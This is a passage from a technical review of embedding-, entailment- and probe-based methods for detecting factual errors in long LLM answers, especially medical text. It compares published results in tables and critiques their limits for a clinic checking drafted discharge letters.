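The third and fourth sets get the same score, although a third of the claims are wrong in one and none are wrong in the other. Correct samples rarely differ in content on trivia questions, because each answer has room for only one fact. But a 500-word description of a drug can include only some of the facts, so one correct sample may mention the half-life and another the interactions.

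Real encoders depart from this model in several ways. The claims in a letter share a topic, so their vectors aren't perpendicular. If every two different claims have a cosine of $\rho$, the formula becomes

$$\cos=1-\frac{k}{m}\cdot\frac{1-\rho}{1-\rho+m\rho}.$$

With $\rho=0.5$, replacing one claim in 30 leaves a cosine of 0.999. At this $\rho$, changing a given share of the claims also has less effect in longer letters, so a threshold tuned on short notes could miss long letters that are just as unreliable.

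Pooling also works on tokens, not claims, so a wordy claim can count for more than a brief one. Tone and layout may matter too. Bhardwaj and colleagues asked GPT-4.1 to compare texts by GPT 4.1 Mini with texts by two smaller models, on 50 topics where all three models were often wrong. GPT-4.1 described GPT 4.1 Mini's texts as polished and structured, and the others as conversational and repetitive. Bhardwaj and colleagues conclude that such qualities affect the embeddings, though GPT-4.1 compared only the texts, not the embeddings.

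### Semantic isotropy on 500-word answers

The strongest case for embedding whole answers comes from the same study. Bhardwaj and colleagues chose 1,182 subjects with Wikipedia articles, of which 182 were people from the biography benchmark FactScore-Bio and 1,000 were subjects from TriviaQA. They asked Llama 3.1 8B, Phi 3.5 Mini and GPT 4.1 Mini to write roughly 500 words on each subject at temperature 0.7, ten times for the biographies and up to twenty times for the TriviaQA subjects.

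GPT 4.1 Mini then split each text into short statements and marked a statement as true only if the Wikipedia article supported it. A subject's factuality is the share of true statements, averaged over all samples for that subject. The study measures how well each score predicts factuality with $R^2$, the share of the variation between subjects that a straight-line fit explains. This equals the square of the correlation between the score and factuality.

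The table gives $R^2$ for four baselines and for isotropy with four of the 13 encoders. LUQ-Atomic splits each text into claims and uses an NLI model to check them against the other samples.

| Score | TriviaQA subjects, Llama | TriviaQA subjects, Phi | TriviaQA subjects, GPT | Biographies, Llama | Biographies, Phi | Biographies, GPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 0.09 | 0.26 | 0.00 | 0.09 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
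| Semantic entropy | 0.03 | 0.08 | 0.00 | 0.16 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| EigenScore | 0.02 | 0.00 | – | 0.07 | 0.02 | – |
| LUQ-Atomic | 0.03 | 0.23 | 0.10 | 0.38 | 0.10 | 0.12 |
| Isotropy, Nomic V1 | 0.27 | 0.36 | 0.14 | 0.45 | 0.27 | 0.42 |
| Isotropy, Gemini | 0.24 | 0.43 | 0.03 | 0.44 | 0.24 | 0.34 |
| Isotropy, OpenAI small | 0.16 | 0.28 | 0.00 | 0.44 | 0.27 | 0.31 |
| Isotropy, Qwen 3 8B | 0.00 | 0.12 | 0.13 | 0.43 | 0.28 | 0.33 |

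On biographies, isotropy beat every baseline with all 13 encoders and all three answering models. Once the samples had been generated, scoring twenty texts took 1.8 seconds on one GPU, compared with about 300 seconds for LUQ-Atomic. Six to eight samples worked nearly as well as ten.

On the TriviaQA subjects, isotropy's performance depends heavily on the encoder. On Llama's texts, it did worse than perplexity with five of the 13 encoders. On GPT 4.1 Mini's, it did worse than LUQ-Atomic with ten. These full results don't support Bhardwaj and colleagues' claim that isotropy outperforms existing methods across the board. Qwen 3 8B was the worst encoder for Llama's texts but among the best three for GPT 4.1 Mini's, so a clinic that chooses an encoder using one model's answers may have to choose again when it changes models.

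Isotropy also requires some tuning, although it is described as free of "hyperparameter selection". Nomic V1 has no recommended way of pooling its token vectors, so Bhardwaj and colleagues averaged them after finding that the last token's vector gave a weak score. The choice of formula mattered less. On Phi's TriviaQA texts, the log-determinant matched the entropy with the Gemini encoder and beat it with Nomic (0.39 against 0.35).

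Changing the grading method had a large effect, even though the texts and isotropy scores stayed the same. FactScore, an older method, splits each biography into about 100 facts instead of 28 statements. With FactScore labels, Nomic's $R^2$ on biographies rose from 0.45 to 0.74 for Llama, from 0.27 to 0.60 for Phi and from 0.42 to 0.55 for GPT 4.1 Mini.

To test the effect of length, Bhardwaj and colleagues had Llama write about 1,000 words on each TriviaQA subject, then cut the texts at sentence ends near 125, 250, 375, 500 and 750 words. $R^2$ stayed roughly level for most encoders and rose with length for OpenAI's. The simple averaging model predicts a level $R^2$, since both its cosine and the factuality measure depend on shares of claims instead of counts. But the first 125 words of a long text differ from a 125-word answer, which would have to fit in the main facts. The study also fits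 a new line at each length, so it doesn't show that a threshold set on short texts would work on long ones.

The scores in these experiments predict the average factuality of everything a model writes about a subject. They don't identify which of the ten texts is most factual or which claims are wrong. A clinic could use such a score to flag all drafts about a rare drug for checking, but a pharmacist would still have to read each draft in full to find the errors.

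Part of the $R^2$ could also come from how well known each subject is. In the study's illustration, texts about Nelson Mandela were highly factual and texts about the singer Adam Faith were not. Training data usually contains less about obscure subjects, so a model's texts about them will vary more and contain more errors. Their Wikipedia articles are also likely to be shorter, and the grader counts anything missing from the article as false. The study doesn't compare isotropy with a simple control such as article length. How well known the subject is would not help predict errors in letters about individual patients.

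### Well-documented subjects

Bouchard, Chauhan and colleagues (2026) partly test this shortcut in *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs*. They used 500 biographies and 400 prompts about chemical elements, scientific laws, nerves and mountains, choosing the 100 subjects with the longest Wikipedia articles in each of these four categories. Each of five models wrote one answer and ten further samples per prompt. The biographies averaged 80 to 96 words and the other answers 132 to 156. Gemini 2.5 Flash graded every claim against the subject's Wikipedia article.

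One baseline embeds whole texts and averages the cosine similarity between the answer and each of its samples. For each confidence score, the table gives the range, across the five models, of its correlation with the answer's factuality.

| Confidence score | Biographies | Science and geography |
|---|---|---|
| Cosine similarity of whole answers | 0.37 to 0.56 | −0.02 to 0.14 |
| BERTScore (matches token vectors) | 0.54 to 0.67 | −0.22 to 0.21 |
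| Whole answers don't contradict each other (NLI) | 0.18 to 0.45 | 0.24 to 0.62 |
| Samples entail each claim (NLI) | 0.56 to 0.73 | 0.09 to 0.50 |
| Repeated answers to a question about each claim don't contradict each other (NLI) | 0.36 to 0.61 | 0.37 to 0.61 |

On science and geography, the cosine similarity of whole answers is almost useless. This would be expected if it mainly reflected how well known a subject is, because every subject in that set is well documented. The longer answers could also explain the result, and subjects of similar prominence may differ less in factuality, which would lower any correlation. The claim-by-claim entailment score also did much worse, but two of the NLI scores held up, so the new subjects didn't make the task impossible.

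Harmless variation may also have contributed. Bouchard and colleagues found 2.2 to 3.2 times as many distinct claims across the ten samples as in a single answer. Some of the extra claims were errors, but more accurate models didn't always vary less. On science and geography, GPT-4o was more accurate than Gemini 2.5 Pro (74% of claims correct, compared with 69%), but its samples also varied more (a ratio of 2.8, compared with 2.2). A spread score could easily rank the more accurate model's answers as less reliable.

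### Scoring sentences and claims

Scores that compare samples can avoid the averaging by splitting the answer, as some reference scores do. The simplest claim-level method in the comparison uses a language model to list the claims in an answer and an NLI model to estimate how strongly each sample entails each claim. For sentences, Bouchard and colleagues tested the same entailment score and an embedding version, which finds the most similar sentence in each sample and averages those similarities. The table gives AUROC for detecting errors.

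| Unit and score | Biographies | Science and geography |
|---|---|---|
| Claims, entailment | 0.72 to 0.79 | 0.67 to 0.72 |
| Sentences, entailment | 0.65 to 0.72 | 0.56 to 0.67 |
| Sentences, cosine similarity | 0.59 to 0.68 | 0.51 to 0.62 |

On sentences, entailment beat cosine similarity with all five models on both datasets. Results for claims and sentences are harder to compare. A sentence holds about five claims, and a single unsupported one can make it wrong, so only 35% to 53% of the biography sentences were right, against 65% to 79% of the claims. The sentence labels are probably noisier too. When GPT-4o regraded a sample, its labels matched Gemini's on 89% to 92% of claims but only 82% to 85% of sentences.

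Nobody in this comparison tested embeddings of single claims. Bouchard and colleagues skipped matching claims with claims because it would have taken about 6,250 NLI comparisons per prompt. Cosine similarities would take far less compute, although a language model would still have to split every sample into claims.

Claim scores also let a clinic edit a draft instead of rejecting it. When Bouchard and colleagues removed the lower-scoring half of the claims from Gemini 2.5 Flash's biographies, accuracy rose from 72% to about 90%. Those figures imply that the edit also removed more than a third of the true claims. Losing true claims may be acceptable in a biography, but a discharge letter that omits a true allergy warning could harm a patient.

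They also report that claim thresholds transfer well between the two datasets. For the entailment score on Llama 4's biographies, F1 was 0.84 with a threshold tuned on biographies and 0.81 with one tuned on science and geography. On science and geography, F1 was 0.84 with that dataset's own threshold and 0.83 with the one from biographies. But F1 here measures how well the method picks out correct claims, and accepting every claim would have given about 0.81 on biographies and 0.85 on science and geography. F1 therefore had little room to fall when the thresholds were swapped.

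### Probes trained on long or short answers

Probes can also locate errors from hidden states, which the model already computes for every token. In *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025) trained probes to flag invented entities, a term they use for names, dates, citations and similar details. They had several models write long, detailed texts about science, famous people and court cases. Claude 4 Sonnet then searched the web for each entity and marked it as supported or not, and each token in an entity took that entity's label.

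The linear probe reads each token's hidden state 95% of the way through the network. An entity's score is the highest probability of error among its tokens, since a wrong date may differ from the right one only in its last digits. A stronger version also trains small adapters inside the model (LoRA). The table gives AUROC for Llama 3.1 8B after training on a mixture of long and short answers.

| Test set | Token entropy | Semantic entropy | Linear probe | Probe with adapters |
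|---|---|---|---|---|
| LongFact (long) | 0.74 | 0.72 | 0.85 | 0.89 |
| HealthBench (long, medical prompts not used in training) | 0.67 | 0.65 | 0.86 | 0.90 |
| TriviaQA (short) | 0.94 | 0.91 | 0.92 | 0.97 |

The untrained scores do well on trivia but much worse on long texts, while the probes remain useful on both. The probes did no worse on the medical prompts. This result looks very different from ProbeDrift's, but the shift is milder. The task was still to produce long factual text, the test labels came from the same kind of labelling as the training labels, and the training set of about 25,000 texts covered many subjects.

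To isolate the effect of length, Obeso and colleagues trained some linear probes only on long answers and others only on short ones. When tested on short answers, the long-trained probes came within 0.05 AUROC of the short-trained ones. When tested on long answers, the short-trained probes trailed by about 0.10, and more short training data didn't close the gap. A likely reason is that a trivia answer has one entity to judge, whereas a long text has many kinds of entity in many positions. A clinic that wants its probe to work on letters should therefore include letters in the training data, even though short answers are much easier to grade.

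This experiment scores only short spans, so it doesn't conflict with the poor result that Stacey and colleagues got for whole answers. A probe that works on single dates may still be unreliable on a whole letter.

The probes are also far too unreliable to replace a reader. On LongFact, the version with adapters caught 68% of the wrong entities at a threshold that flagged 10% of the correct ones. At those rates, in a letter with 27 correct entities and three wrong ones, it would catch about two errors and raise about three false alarms. Errors in the labels, which Claude produced, limit what the test can show. A person who checked 50 of the labels agreed with 84% of them. In texts with planted errors, Claude found 81% of the errors but also flagged 16% of the unchanged entities.

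Some errors misstate the relation between real entities, as when a letter assigns a real drug to the wrong diagnosis. Obeso and colleagues say their method can miss these errors, though their labels sometimes cover a whole phrase when the mistake doesn't fit a single entity.

These probes can also score another model's text, as Rathmayr and colleagues' observers do. When Obeso and colleagues applied each model's probe to text from the other four models, AUROC usually stayed within 0.02 to 0.04 of its value on the model's own text.

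### Long answers with one correct form

Noisy labels make it hard to tell whether the estimator or the grader is wrong. Amit and colleagues avoid this problem with a benchmark called SALT, whose tasks each have exactly one correct output. The tasks include writing out the complement of a DNA strand, multiplying matrices, and listing in order every colour mentioned in a passage. A program compares each item with the known answer, so the labels contain no errors of judgement. Answer length varies a lot between tasks, with about 97 items in the DNA task but only about three in matrix multiplication.

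Amit and colleagues found that, across more than 50 models, scores based on token probabilities ranked whole lines of output clearly better than single items. When they compared single items within the same answer, many models had AUROCs between 0.45 and 0.70. Poor grading can't explain these low values, so locating an error inside a long answer is itself hard. They tested only token probabilities and the confidence that models state in words, so their results are a baseline for methods that use embeddings or probes.

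SALT also shows that errors in a long answer tend to cluster. When 15% of the earlier items in an answer were wrong, the next item was right only about half the time. To test whether earlier errors cause later ones, Amit and colleagues altered earlier items in the DNA task and had the model rewrite a later one. Adding errors lowered the chance that the later item was correct by 23 percentage points on average, and fixing errors raised it by 12. If prose behaves similarly, a bad letter will often contain several errors, which makes it easier for a single embedding to detect than the one-in-30 example suggests. A letter whose only error is a wrong dose would still be hard to detect.

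In pairs of otherwise identical models, training a model to reason step by step greatly improved its accuracy but lowered the AUROC of its confidence scores, meaning the scores were worse at ranking correct answers above wrong ones. Prompting for step-by-step reasoning had a similar but weaker effect. A clinic that moves to a reasoning model may therefore get fewer errors, but those errors may be harder to find.

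Müller, Popovič and colleagues (2026) collected 685,000 long answers to science and mathematics questions for *Benchmarking Uncertainty Calibration in Large Language Model Long-Form Question Answering*. The models reasoned at length, but the questions were multiple-choice or arithmetic, so only the final choice or number was marked right or wrong. The benchmark compares four confidence scores, none of them based on embeddings. Because it tests calibration, it includes only scores between 0 and 1, which excludes most spread scores in their raw form.

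The most reliable of the four methods was the share of ten runs that reached the same final answer. The models' stated confidence clustered at a few high values and mostly had little relation to correctness. Another method multiplies the confidence scores of all the tokens together, so its scores shrink towards zero in long answers, as MSP's do.

If a draft argues for one recommendation, the clinic could therefore extract the recommendation from each sample and compare only those, using embeddings if the wording varies. Differences in reasoning would then not add to the spread. A discharge letter with thirty separate facts has no single conclusion to extract, so the clinic would have to score its claims one by one.

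## Testing on medical, scientific and other specialist text

An embedding-based estimator can fail on specialist text because its encoder gives nearly the same vector to two drugs that a pharmacist would easily tell apart, or because its classifier was trained on graded answers about other subjects. A clinic using the estimator could fix the classifier by retraining it on graded medical answers, but it would have to replace a weak encoder.

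A crossed test can separate these causes. The clinic would use general answers to train one classifier on embeddings from a general encoder and another on embeddings from a medical encoder, then train both again with medical answers. If the medical encoder does better with both sets of answers, the encoder was at fault. Spread scores have no classifier to retrain, but disagreement between samples may be a weaker sign of error on some subjects, in which case a better encoder won't help much.

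### General encoders on specialist text

Khodadad, Astaraki and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Domain Specification of Embedding Models in Medicine*, compared 17 encoders on 51 medical tasks. They trained one of these, MedTE, by fine-tuning the general encoder GTE-Base on two million pairs of related medical texts. In the table, "matching" is the F1 score for deciding whether two texts belong together, such as a sentence and its paraphrase. "Retrieval" measures how highly an encoder ranks the right document for a query, where 1 is perfect.

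| Encoder | Medical training text | Contrastive training | Average, all tasks | Matching | Retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | no | no | 0.362 | 0.63 | 0.08 |
| Bio-ClinicalBERT | yes | no | 0.349 | 0.63 | 0.05 |
| all-MiniLM-L6-v2 | no | yes | 0.501 | 0.66 | 0.34 |
| GTE-Base | no | yes | 0.529 | 0.69 | 0.41 |
| MedEmbed | yes | yes | 0.539 | 0.68 | 0.39 |
| MedTE | yes | yes | 0.578 | 0.74 | 0.45 |

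Contrastive training matters far more here than training on medical text. Bio-ClinicalBERT was trained on hospital notes but not to place similar texts close together, and it does slightly worse than ordinary BERT. The word "clinical" in an encoder's name is therefore not enough reason for a clinic to choose it. An earlier comparison, *Generalist embedding models are better at short-context clinical semantic search* (2024), had a similar result. The three encoders that best matched reworded diagnosis descriptions to the originals were all general ones.

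Training on medical text does help when it includes contrastive training. MedTE scores 0.05 higher on average than GTE-Base, the model it started from, and 0.09 higher on descriptions of clinical trials. Khodadad and colleagues removed the benchmark's data from MedTE's training set, but the training set and the benchmark still draw on many of the same sources, so the gain could be smaller on a clinic's own letters.

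Matching is the task closest to what a spread score needs, but the scores there are less impressive than they look, because calling every pair a match gives an F1 of 0.67 if half the pairs match and 0.40 if a quarter do. On MedMCQA, a set of medical exam questions with four options each, all 17 encoders scored 0.39, about what an encoder would get by accepting every option as correct. An encoder's vectors can represent that a question and an answer are both about heart failure without containing any sign that the answer is right.

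General encoders also score lower on financial text. According to *Do We Need Domain-Specific Embedding Models?* (2024), bge-en-icl led the general benchmark MTEB with a score of 71.67 but reached only 63.09 on FinMTEB, a financial version. OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small fell only from 62.26 to 61.36, so bge-en-icl's lead over it shrank from 9.41 points to 1.73. The two benchmarks contain different datasets, and some of the drop may only reflect harder financial tasks. But the survey *LLMs are Also Effective Embedding Models* (2024) reports that simple word counts sometimes beat neural encoders at judging the similarity of financial texts, which task difficulty does not explain as easily. The survey describes similar weaknesses of general encoders in chemistry.

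*Evaluating Open-Weight Large Language Models for Structured Data Extraction* (2025) uses an encoder trained on medical text, but warns that even this encoder may rate "Evidence of tumour" and "No evidence of tumour" as very similar.

### Geometric Volume on medical questions

These benchmarks test encoders rather than uncertainty scores. The most favourable evidence for an embedding-based score on medical text comes from Phillips and colleagues. They tested Geometric Volume, their measure of how much space the sampled answers span, on two medical datasets. MedicalQA has 500 exam questions that call for long answers. K-QA has 201 questions from real patients, with reference answers that physicians reviewed. GPT-4o graded the answers to both. The table shows AUROC averaged over the same four answering models as before, with TriviaQA included for comparison.

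| Score | TriviaQA | MedicalQA | K-QA |
|---|---|---|---|
| P(true) | 0.696 | 0.687 | 0.645 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.780 | 0.678 | 0.648 |
| Semantic Volume | 0.757 | 0.616 | 0.663 |
| Geometric Volume | 0.777 | 0.656 | 0.695 |

On K-QA, Geometric Volume had the best AUROC with three of the four models, which supports Phillips and colleagues' description of their medical results as superior to those of earlier methods. However, K-QA has only 201 questions, so the standard error is about 0.04, and most of the leads are smaller than that. On MedicalQA, Geometric Volume was best with only GPT-4o mini, with an AUROC of 0.609. Asking a model whether its answer was correct worked better on average.

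Geometric Volume drops by 0.12 from TriviaQA to MedicalQA, while semantic entropy, which doesn't use a sentence encoder, drops by 0.10 and P(true) hardly changes. Most of Geometric Volume's drop therefore probably has little to do with the encoder, although the NLI model behind semantic entropy could also be less accurate on medical terms. A likelier explanation is that disagreement between samples is a poorer guide to error when answers are long and a question has several acceptable ones. The grading also differed, since the TriviaQA labels came from word overlap.

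Specialist questions aren't always harder for these methods. In *Embedding Semantic Entropy* (2026), the older semantic entropy baseline had an AUROC of 0.842 on BioASQ's biomedical questions and 0.787 on TriviaQA. P(true) also did better on BioASQ, with 0.790 compared with 0.670. BioASQ's many yes-or-no questions may account for the higher scores.

### Swapping the encoder

Phillips and colleagues also tested the effect of changing only the encoder. They recomputed Geometric Volume with four encoders, from the 22-million-parameter all-MiniLM-L6-v2 to their default model, which has 1.5 billion parameters.

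| Dataset and answering model | gte-Qwen2-1.5B (default) | EmbeddingGemma-300M | Qwen3-Embedding-0.6B | all-MiniLM-L6-v2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedicalQA, GPT-4o mini | 0.596 | 0.615 | 0.567 | 0.597 |
| MedicalQA, Llama 3.1 8B | 0.681 | 0.665 | 0.654 | 0.679 |
| K-QA, GPT-4o mini | 0.671 | 0.707 | 0.667 | 0.665 |
| K-QA, Llama 3.1 8B | 0.704 | 0.659 | 0.651 | 0.695 |

The encoders' averages over the four rows range from 0.635 to 0.663. The rows range from 0.594 to 0.678, so the questions and the answering model mattered more than the encoder. The smallest encoder did about as well as the default. Within a row, the best and worst encoders differ by 0.03 to 0.05. Much of that may be noise, because the default encoder's results changed by up to 0.024 between this experiment and the main one.

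All four encoders are general-purpose, so the test can't show whether a medical one would do better. *Uncertainty Is Not a Safety Net for Clinical VQA* (2026), a study of questions about medical images, provides some evidence that it would, because radial dispersion worked better there with a biomedical encoder than with all-MiniLM-L6-v2, the encoder Nguyen and colleagues had used. The choice of encoder also made a large difference in Bhardwaj and colleagues' tests on 500-word texts. A clinic with graded answers of its own should try two or three encoders on the same sampled answers before choosing one, since this takes little extra work.

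### Choosing among the sampled answers

Phillips and colleagues rank the individual sampled answers with a second score, Geometric Suspicion. The score is high for an answer that lies far from its nearest neighbours, far from the average answer, or close to an archetype needed to represent few other answers. The system then replaces its default answer with the sampled answer that has the lowest score.

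On MedicalQA this lowered the share of wrong answers by 5 to 9 percentage points, depending on the model, and on K-QA by 15 to 31. These figures cover only questions for which the samples included both right and wrong answers. On the same questions, the older score Degree lowered the share by 4 to 9 points on MedicalQA and 12 to 32 on K-QA, so the geometry added little.

The method depends on most samples being right. Phillips and colleagues found that, across all their datasets, the right answers were the isolated ones when more than three-quarters of the samples were wrong. In a specialty where the model performs poorly, choosing the most typical answer would therefore tend to select a wrong one.

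### Agreement on diagnoses and treatments

An earlier study, which Testoni and Calixto set out to extend, also tested embeddings on medical answers. First posted in 2024, it covered GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Llama 2 70B and Llama 3 70B, all of which are now old. The questions were open-ended patient cases from medical exams, the *New England Journal of Medicine* and a set written for the study. Each model answered every question 15 times, and physicians graded the answers.

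Measuring agreement by the cosine similarity of the answers' embeddings gave the best discrimination, with AUROCs of 0.68 to 0.79, compared with 0.66 to 0.74 when GPT-4 counted how many answers matched the most common one. But nearly all the cosine similarities fell between 0.8 and 1.0, so they would be overconfident if read as probabilities, since GPT-4 got 69% of the exam cases and 32% of the journal cases right. A clinic would need graded reference cases to recalibrate the similarities, whereas GPT-4's counts were better calibrated without this step.

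Most methods distinguished right answers from wrong ones better for diagnoses than for treatments. The best agreement score was 0.79 for diagnosis and 0.71 for treatment with GPT-4, and 0.77 and 0.56 with Llama 2. One likely reason is that treatment questions often have several partly correct answers. The diagnosis figures may also be higher because only the diagnosis set mixed the hard journal cases with easier ones.

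Later work tests newer models but seldom revisits embedding-based estimators. In *Limitations of large language models in clinical problem-solving arising from inflexible reasoning*, agreement between samples still overstated the reliability of o1, Gemini and two DeepSeek models. Larger models were better calibrated than smaller ones but remained overconfident.

### Differences between specialties

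Testoni and Calixto's 2026 benchmark covers far more models and breaks the results down by specialty and question type. None of the methods it reports uses embeddings. They rely on token probabilities, the model's stated confidence, agreement between sampled answers, or surface features of the model's reasoning. Even semantic entropy doesn't compare texts here, because the questions are multiple-choice and it groups answers by the chosen option.

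The benchmark is useful here because no encoder is involved, so an encoder's poor representation of specialist terms can't be the cause of any differences in discrimination between specialties. The table gives the AUROC of semantic entropy for three OpenAI models in seven of the eleven specialties.

| Specialty | GPT-4.1 accuracy | GPT-4.1 | GPT-4.1 mini | GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cardiology | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.72 | 0.71 |
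| Gastroenterology | 0.90 | 0.75 | 0.61 | 0.72 |
| Neurology | 0.88 | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.70 |
| Paediatrics | 0.90 | 0.84 | 0.85 | 0.81 |
| Clinical laboratory science | 0.93 | 0.71 | 0.81 | 0.79 |
| Clinical psychology | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.86 | 0.89 |
| Speech-language pathology | 0.31 | 0.50 | 0.54 | 0.52 |

GPT-4.1 got only about 15 of the 145 cardiology questions wrong, and only six or seven of the 106 in clinical psychology. With so few errors, the estimator's score for a single model and specialty is unreliable, and the standard error in cardiology is 0.05 or more. However, the estimator scores above 0.80 in paediatrics and clinical psychology with all three models, and between 0.70 and 0.75 in neurology. A clinic that tested its estimator on paediatric questions would probably overestimate how well it works in neurology.

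The speech-language pathology results are too doubtful to support conclusions about the specialty. All 13 models in the study answered between 27% and 35% of the questions correctly, close to the 25% expected from guessing, although many of them exceeded 80% elsewhere. Either a very hard specialty or a faulty answer key would produce this pattern. The reported calibration is also inconsistent with the accuracy. For GPT-4.1, the average of the calibration error and the Brier score (the mean squared gap between confidence and correctness) is 0.016, but with 31% accuracy and confidence scores that don't separate right answers from wrong ones, the Brier score alone should be at least 0.21.

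The models did best on questions about definitions and worst on those about procedures and operations, where only one of the ten open models exceeded 70% accuracy. On those questions, that model, the biomedical Llama3-OpenBioLLM-70B, also had the worst discrimination and calibration of the models compared. In general, the harder the type of question, the less the models' confidence differed between right and wrong answers.

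Testoni and Calixto tried embeddings in a side experiment on predicting errors from a model's written reasoning. The embeddings did worse than a regression on three simple counts from that reasoning: its length, the number of self-directed questions, and the number of times "Wait" appeared. The regression had AUROCs of 0.79 and 0.77 on two reasoning models, compared with 0.84 and 0.86 for semantic entropy. Its training and test questions came from the same specialties, so these results aren't evidence that it transfers to a new specialty.

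### A classifier moved to biomedical claims

Chundru and Biswas come closest to running the crossed test on a trained classifier. They took the DeBERTa classifier that had reached an AUROC of 0.977 on HaluEval and applied it unchanged to SciFact, a set of scientific claims paired with evidence from biomedical abstracts. The classifier had to distinguish claims that the evidence contradicts from claims that it supports. They then fine-tuned DeBERTa and PubMedBERT, an encoder pretrained on biomedical papers, on 484 SciFact pairs. The table gives AUROC on 106 held-out pairs.

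| Encoder | Trained on HaluEval only | Trained on SciFact only | Trained on HaluEval, then SciFact |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 0.515 | 0.582 | 0.610 |
| PubMedBERT | – | 0.808 | – |

Only the 0.515 score measures transfer, and it is close to chance. Flagging every claim in the test set, where 37 of the 106 are contradicted, would give exactly the classifier's accuracy of 0.349 and F1 of 0.517. PubMedBERT's 0.808 is an in-domain result, because its training pairs came from the same dataset as the test pairs. This kind of adaptation shows what a clinic might achieve by collecting labels in the new field and fine-tuning on them, not how an existing detector will perform there without them.

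Chundru and Biswas conclude that the pretraining text matters more than the fine-tuning data. Training DeBERTa on SciFact labels instead of HaluEval labels raised its score by only 0.07, about the standard error on so small a test set. Replacing DeBERTa with PubMedBERT, with both trained on SciFact labels, raised the score by 0.23, which is too much to be noise. But the table has no result for PubMedBERT trained on HaluEval alone, which would settle the matter. If that model also did well on SciFact, the encoder would be the main problem. If it scored near 0.5, a biomedical encoder would still need biomedical labels.

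DeBERTa's 0.582 on SciFact could also reflect too few training examples as much as unfamiliar vocabulary. On HaluEval, it learned almost nothing from 2,100 examples, more than four times as many as it got here. SciFact also contains scientific claims instead of chatbot answers, so the fall from 0.977 to 0.515 can't be attributed to biomedical language alone.

*Trustworthy AI for Medicine* (2025) reports a better result for a classifier that uses statistical features instead of embeddings. Its AUC was 0.95 on the clinical trial data it was trained for and 0.96 on paragraphs about medical disorders. The study treats the second set as a completely different medical domain, but both sets are medical and the second is synthetic. This shift is much smaller than the one from general chatbot answers to scientific claims.

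Even with a perfect encoder, specialist text may contain kinds of mistakes that were absent from the classifier's training data. Vaddi and Vaddi collect examples from earlier benchmarks: wrong drug interactions and invented trial results in medicine, plausible but incorrect figures in finance, and calls to the wrong functions in code. A classifier trained to detect swapped names in trivia answers has not been trained on any of these.

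### Fields without direct tests

Medicine is the best-covered specialist field, but the tests above use exam questions, patients' questions and published cases. None uses discharge letters or the questions that clinic staff ask. Nearly all are in English.

There is very little direct evidence on spread and reference scores in law, finance and chemistry. Chundru and Biswas leave legal and financial text to future work. Vaddi and Vaddi included both fields, but they tested classifiers on neurons inside the answering model, so their results don't apply to sentence encoders. The chemistry benchmark measures encoders but doesn't test whether their distances predict wrong answers. The next section covers one broader test, which uses human-written false answers in nine domains.

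Finance at least has suitable test data. *K-FinHallu* (2026) is a benchmark of Korean financial conversations with planted errors, such as "Mortgage Loan" in place of "Credit Loan" or a missing "only" or "minimum". It uses prompted language models as detectors, but its answers would also be a good test of whether an encoder separates such terms. In another financial benchmark, *Beyond Binary Detection* (2026), answers that deviated further from the correct one were often harder to detect as errors. Distance-based scores assume the opposite, so this result raises concerns about using them in finance.

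## Testing on errors that resemble correct answers

A score built on embeddings can miss two kinds of error. The first is a false answer worded like the true one, such as "The capital of Australia is Sydney" instead of "Canberra". The sentences differ by one word, so an encoder may give them almost the same vector. The second is a false answer that the model repeats in every sample, which leaves no disagreement for a spread score to measure. An error can be of both kinds. For example, writing "twice daily" instead of "once daily" changes only one word, and a model that has learned the wrong interval will probably repeat the error in every sample.

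Spread scores can also be unreliable when samples disagree, if the wrong answers are worded like the right one. Suppose five of ten samples name Canberra and five name Sydney, in otherwise identical sentences whose embeddings have a cosine similarity of 0.95. Their average distance from the centroid is 0.16. Ten rewordings of the right answer, with a cosine similarity of 0.9 between every two, have an average distance of 0.30, so the score ranks the rewordings as more uncertain. Semantic entropy is 0.69 for the split set and 0 for the rewordings, provided its NLI model classifies the Canberra and Sydney answers as contradictory.

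### Why an encoder may miss a wrong detail

Marín, who proposed the two grounding indices, argues that this weakness follows from how encoders are trained. A common contrastive loss, for a text with vector $\mathbf{u}_i$ and a related text with vector $\mathbf{u}_i^{+}$, is

$$L_i=-\log\frac{e^{\cos(\mathbf{u}_i,\mathbf{u}_i^{+})/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{\cos(\mathbf{u}_i,\mathbf{u}_j^{+})/\tau}},$$

where $j$ runs over the related texts of every example in the batch and $\tau$ is a constant. The loss is low when a text lies closer to its own partner than to the others, whether or not either text is true. Training therefore groups texts by how people use them, and "Canberra" and "Sydney" both fit a sentence about Australia's capital.

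On this view, each question has a region of plausible answers. Marín's example is the FDIC, which insures bank deposits in the United States. An answer that expands the name as "Federal Department of Inflation Control" introduces foreign content and should fall outside the region. An answer that gives the insurance limit as $500,000 instead of $250,000 should fall inside the region, next to the correct answer.

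The argument is not a proof, and Marín describes a formal proof as open. It gives good reason to expect a fixed distance to fail, but it doesn't rule out detection, because two vectors can be close and still differ in a consistent way. Suppose a wrong city lowers an answer's cosine with the question by 0.01, while cosines vary between questions with a standard deviation of 0.10. If the cosines are normally distributed, the AUROC is $\Phi(0.01/(\sqrt{2}\times0.10))=0.53$, which is little better than guessing. But if the drop is always 0.01, comparing the right and wrong answers to the same question would identify the wrong one every time. A trained classifier might isolate such a difference. Some encoders are also trained on pairs of questions and correct answers, which could lead them to place a question slightly closer to the right city.

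A clinic can easily check its own encoder by changing one drug or number in each approved answer, or adding or removing a "not", and testing whether the score separates the edited answers from the originals. These edits don't represent the mix of errors a model makes, but a score that can't detect them is unlikely to detect similar errors in real drafts.

### Prompted errors and human-written ones

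Marín's results depend heavily on who wrote the false answers. In the May 2026 version of the paper, detection was 88% to 97% on HaluEval, where ChatGPT wrote them, but 69% to 78% on 212 false answers that one person wrote in nine domains. Detection was 56.9% in domains with template-like answers, where a wrong name or figure can fill the same slot as the right one, and 87.8% in domains with declarative answers.

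This is the pattern to expect if the argument is correct. But the 212 answers include only about 24 per domain, and a single writer decided what a false answer looks like. Another writer might have produced more or fewer errors like the Sydney one.

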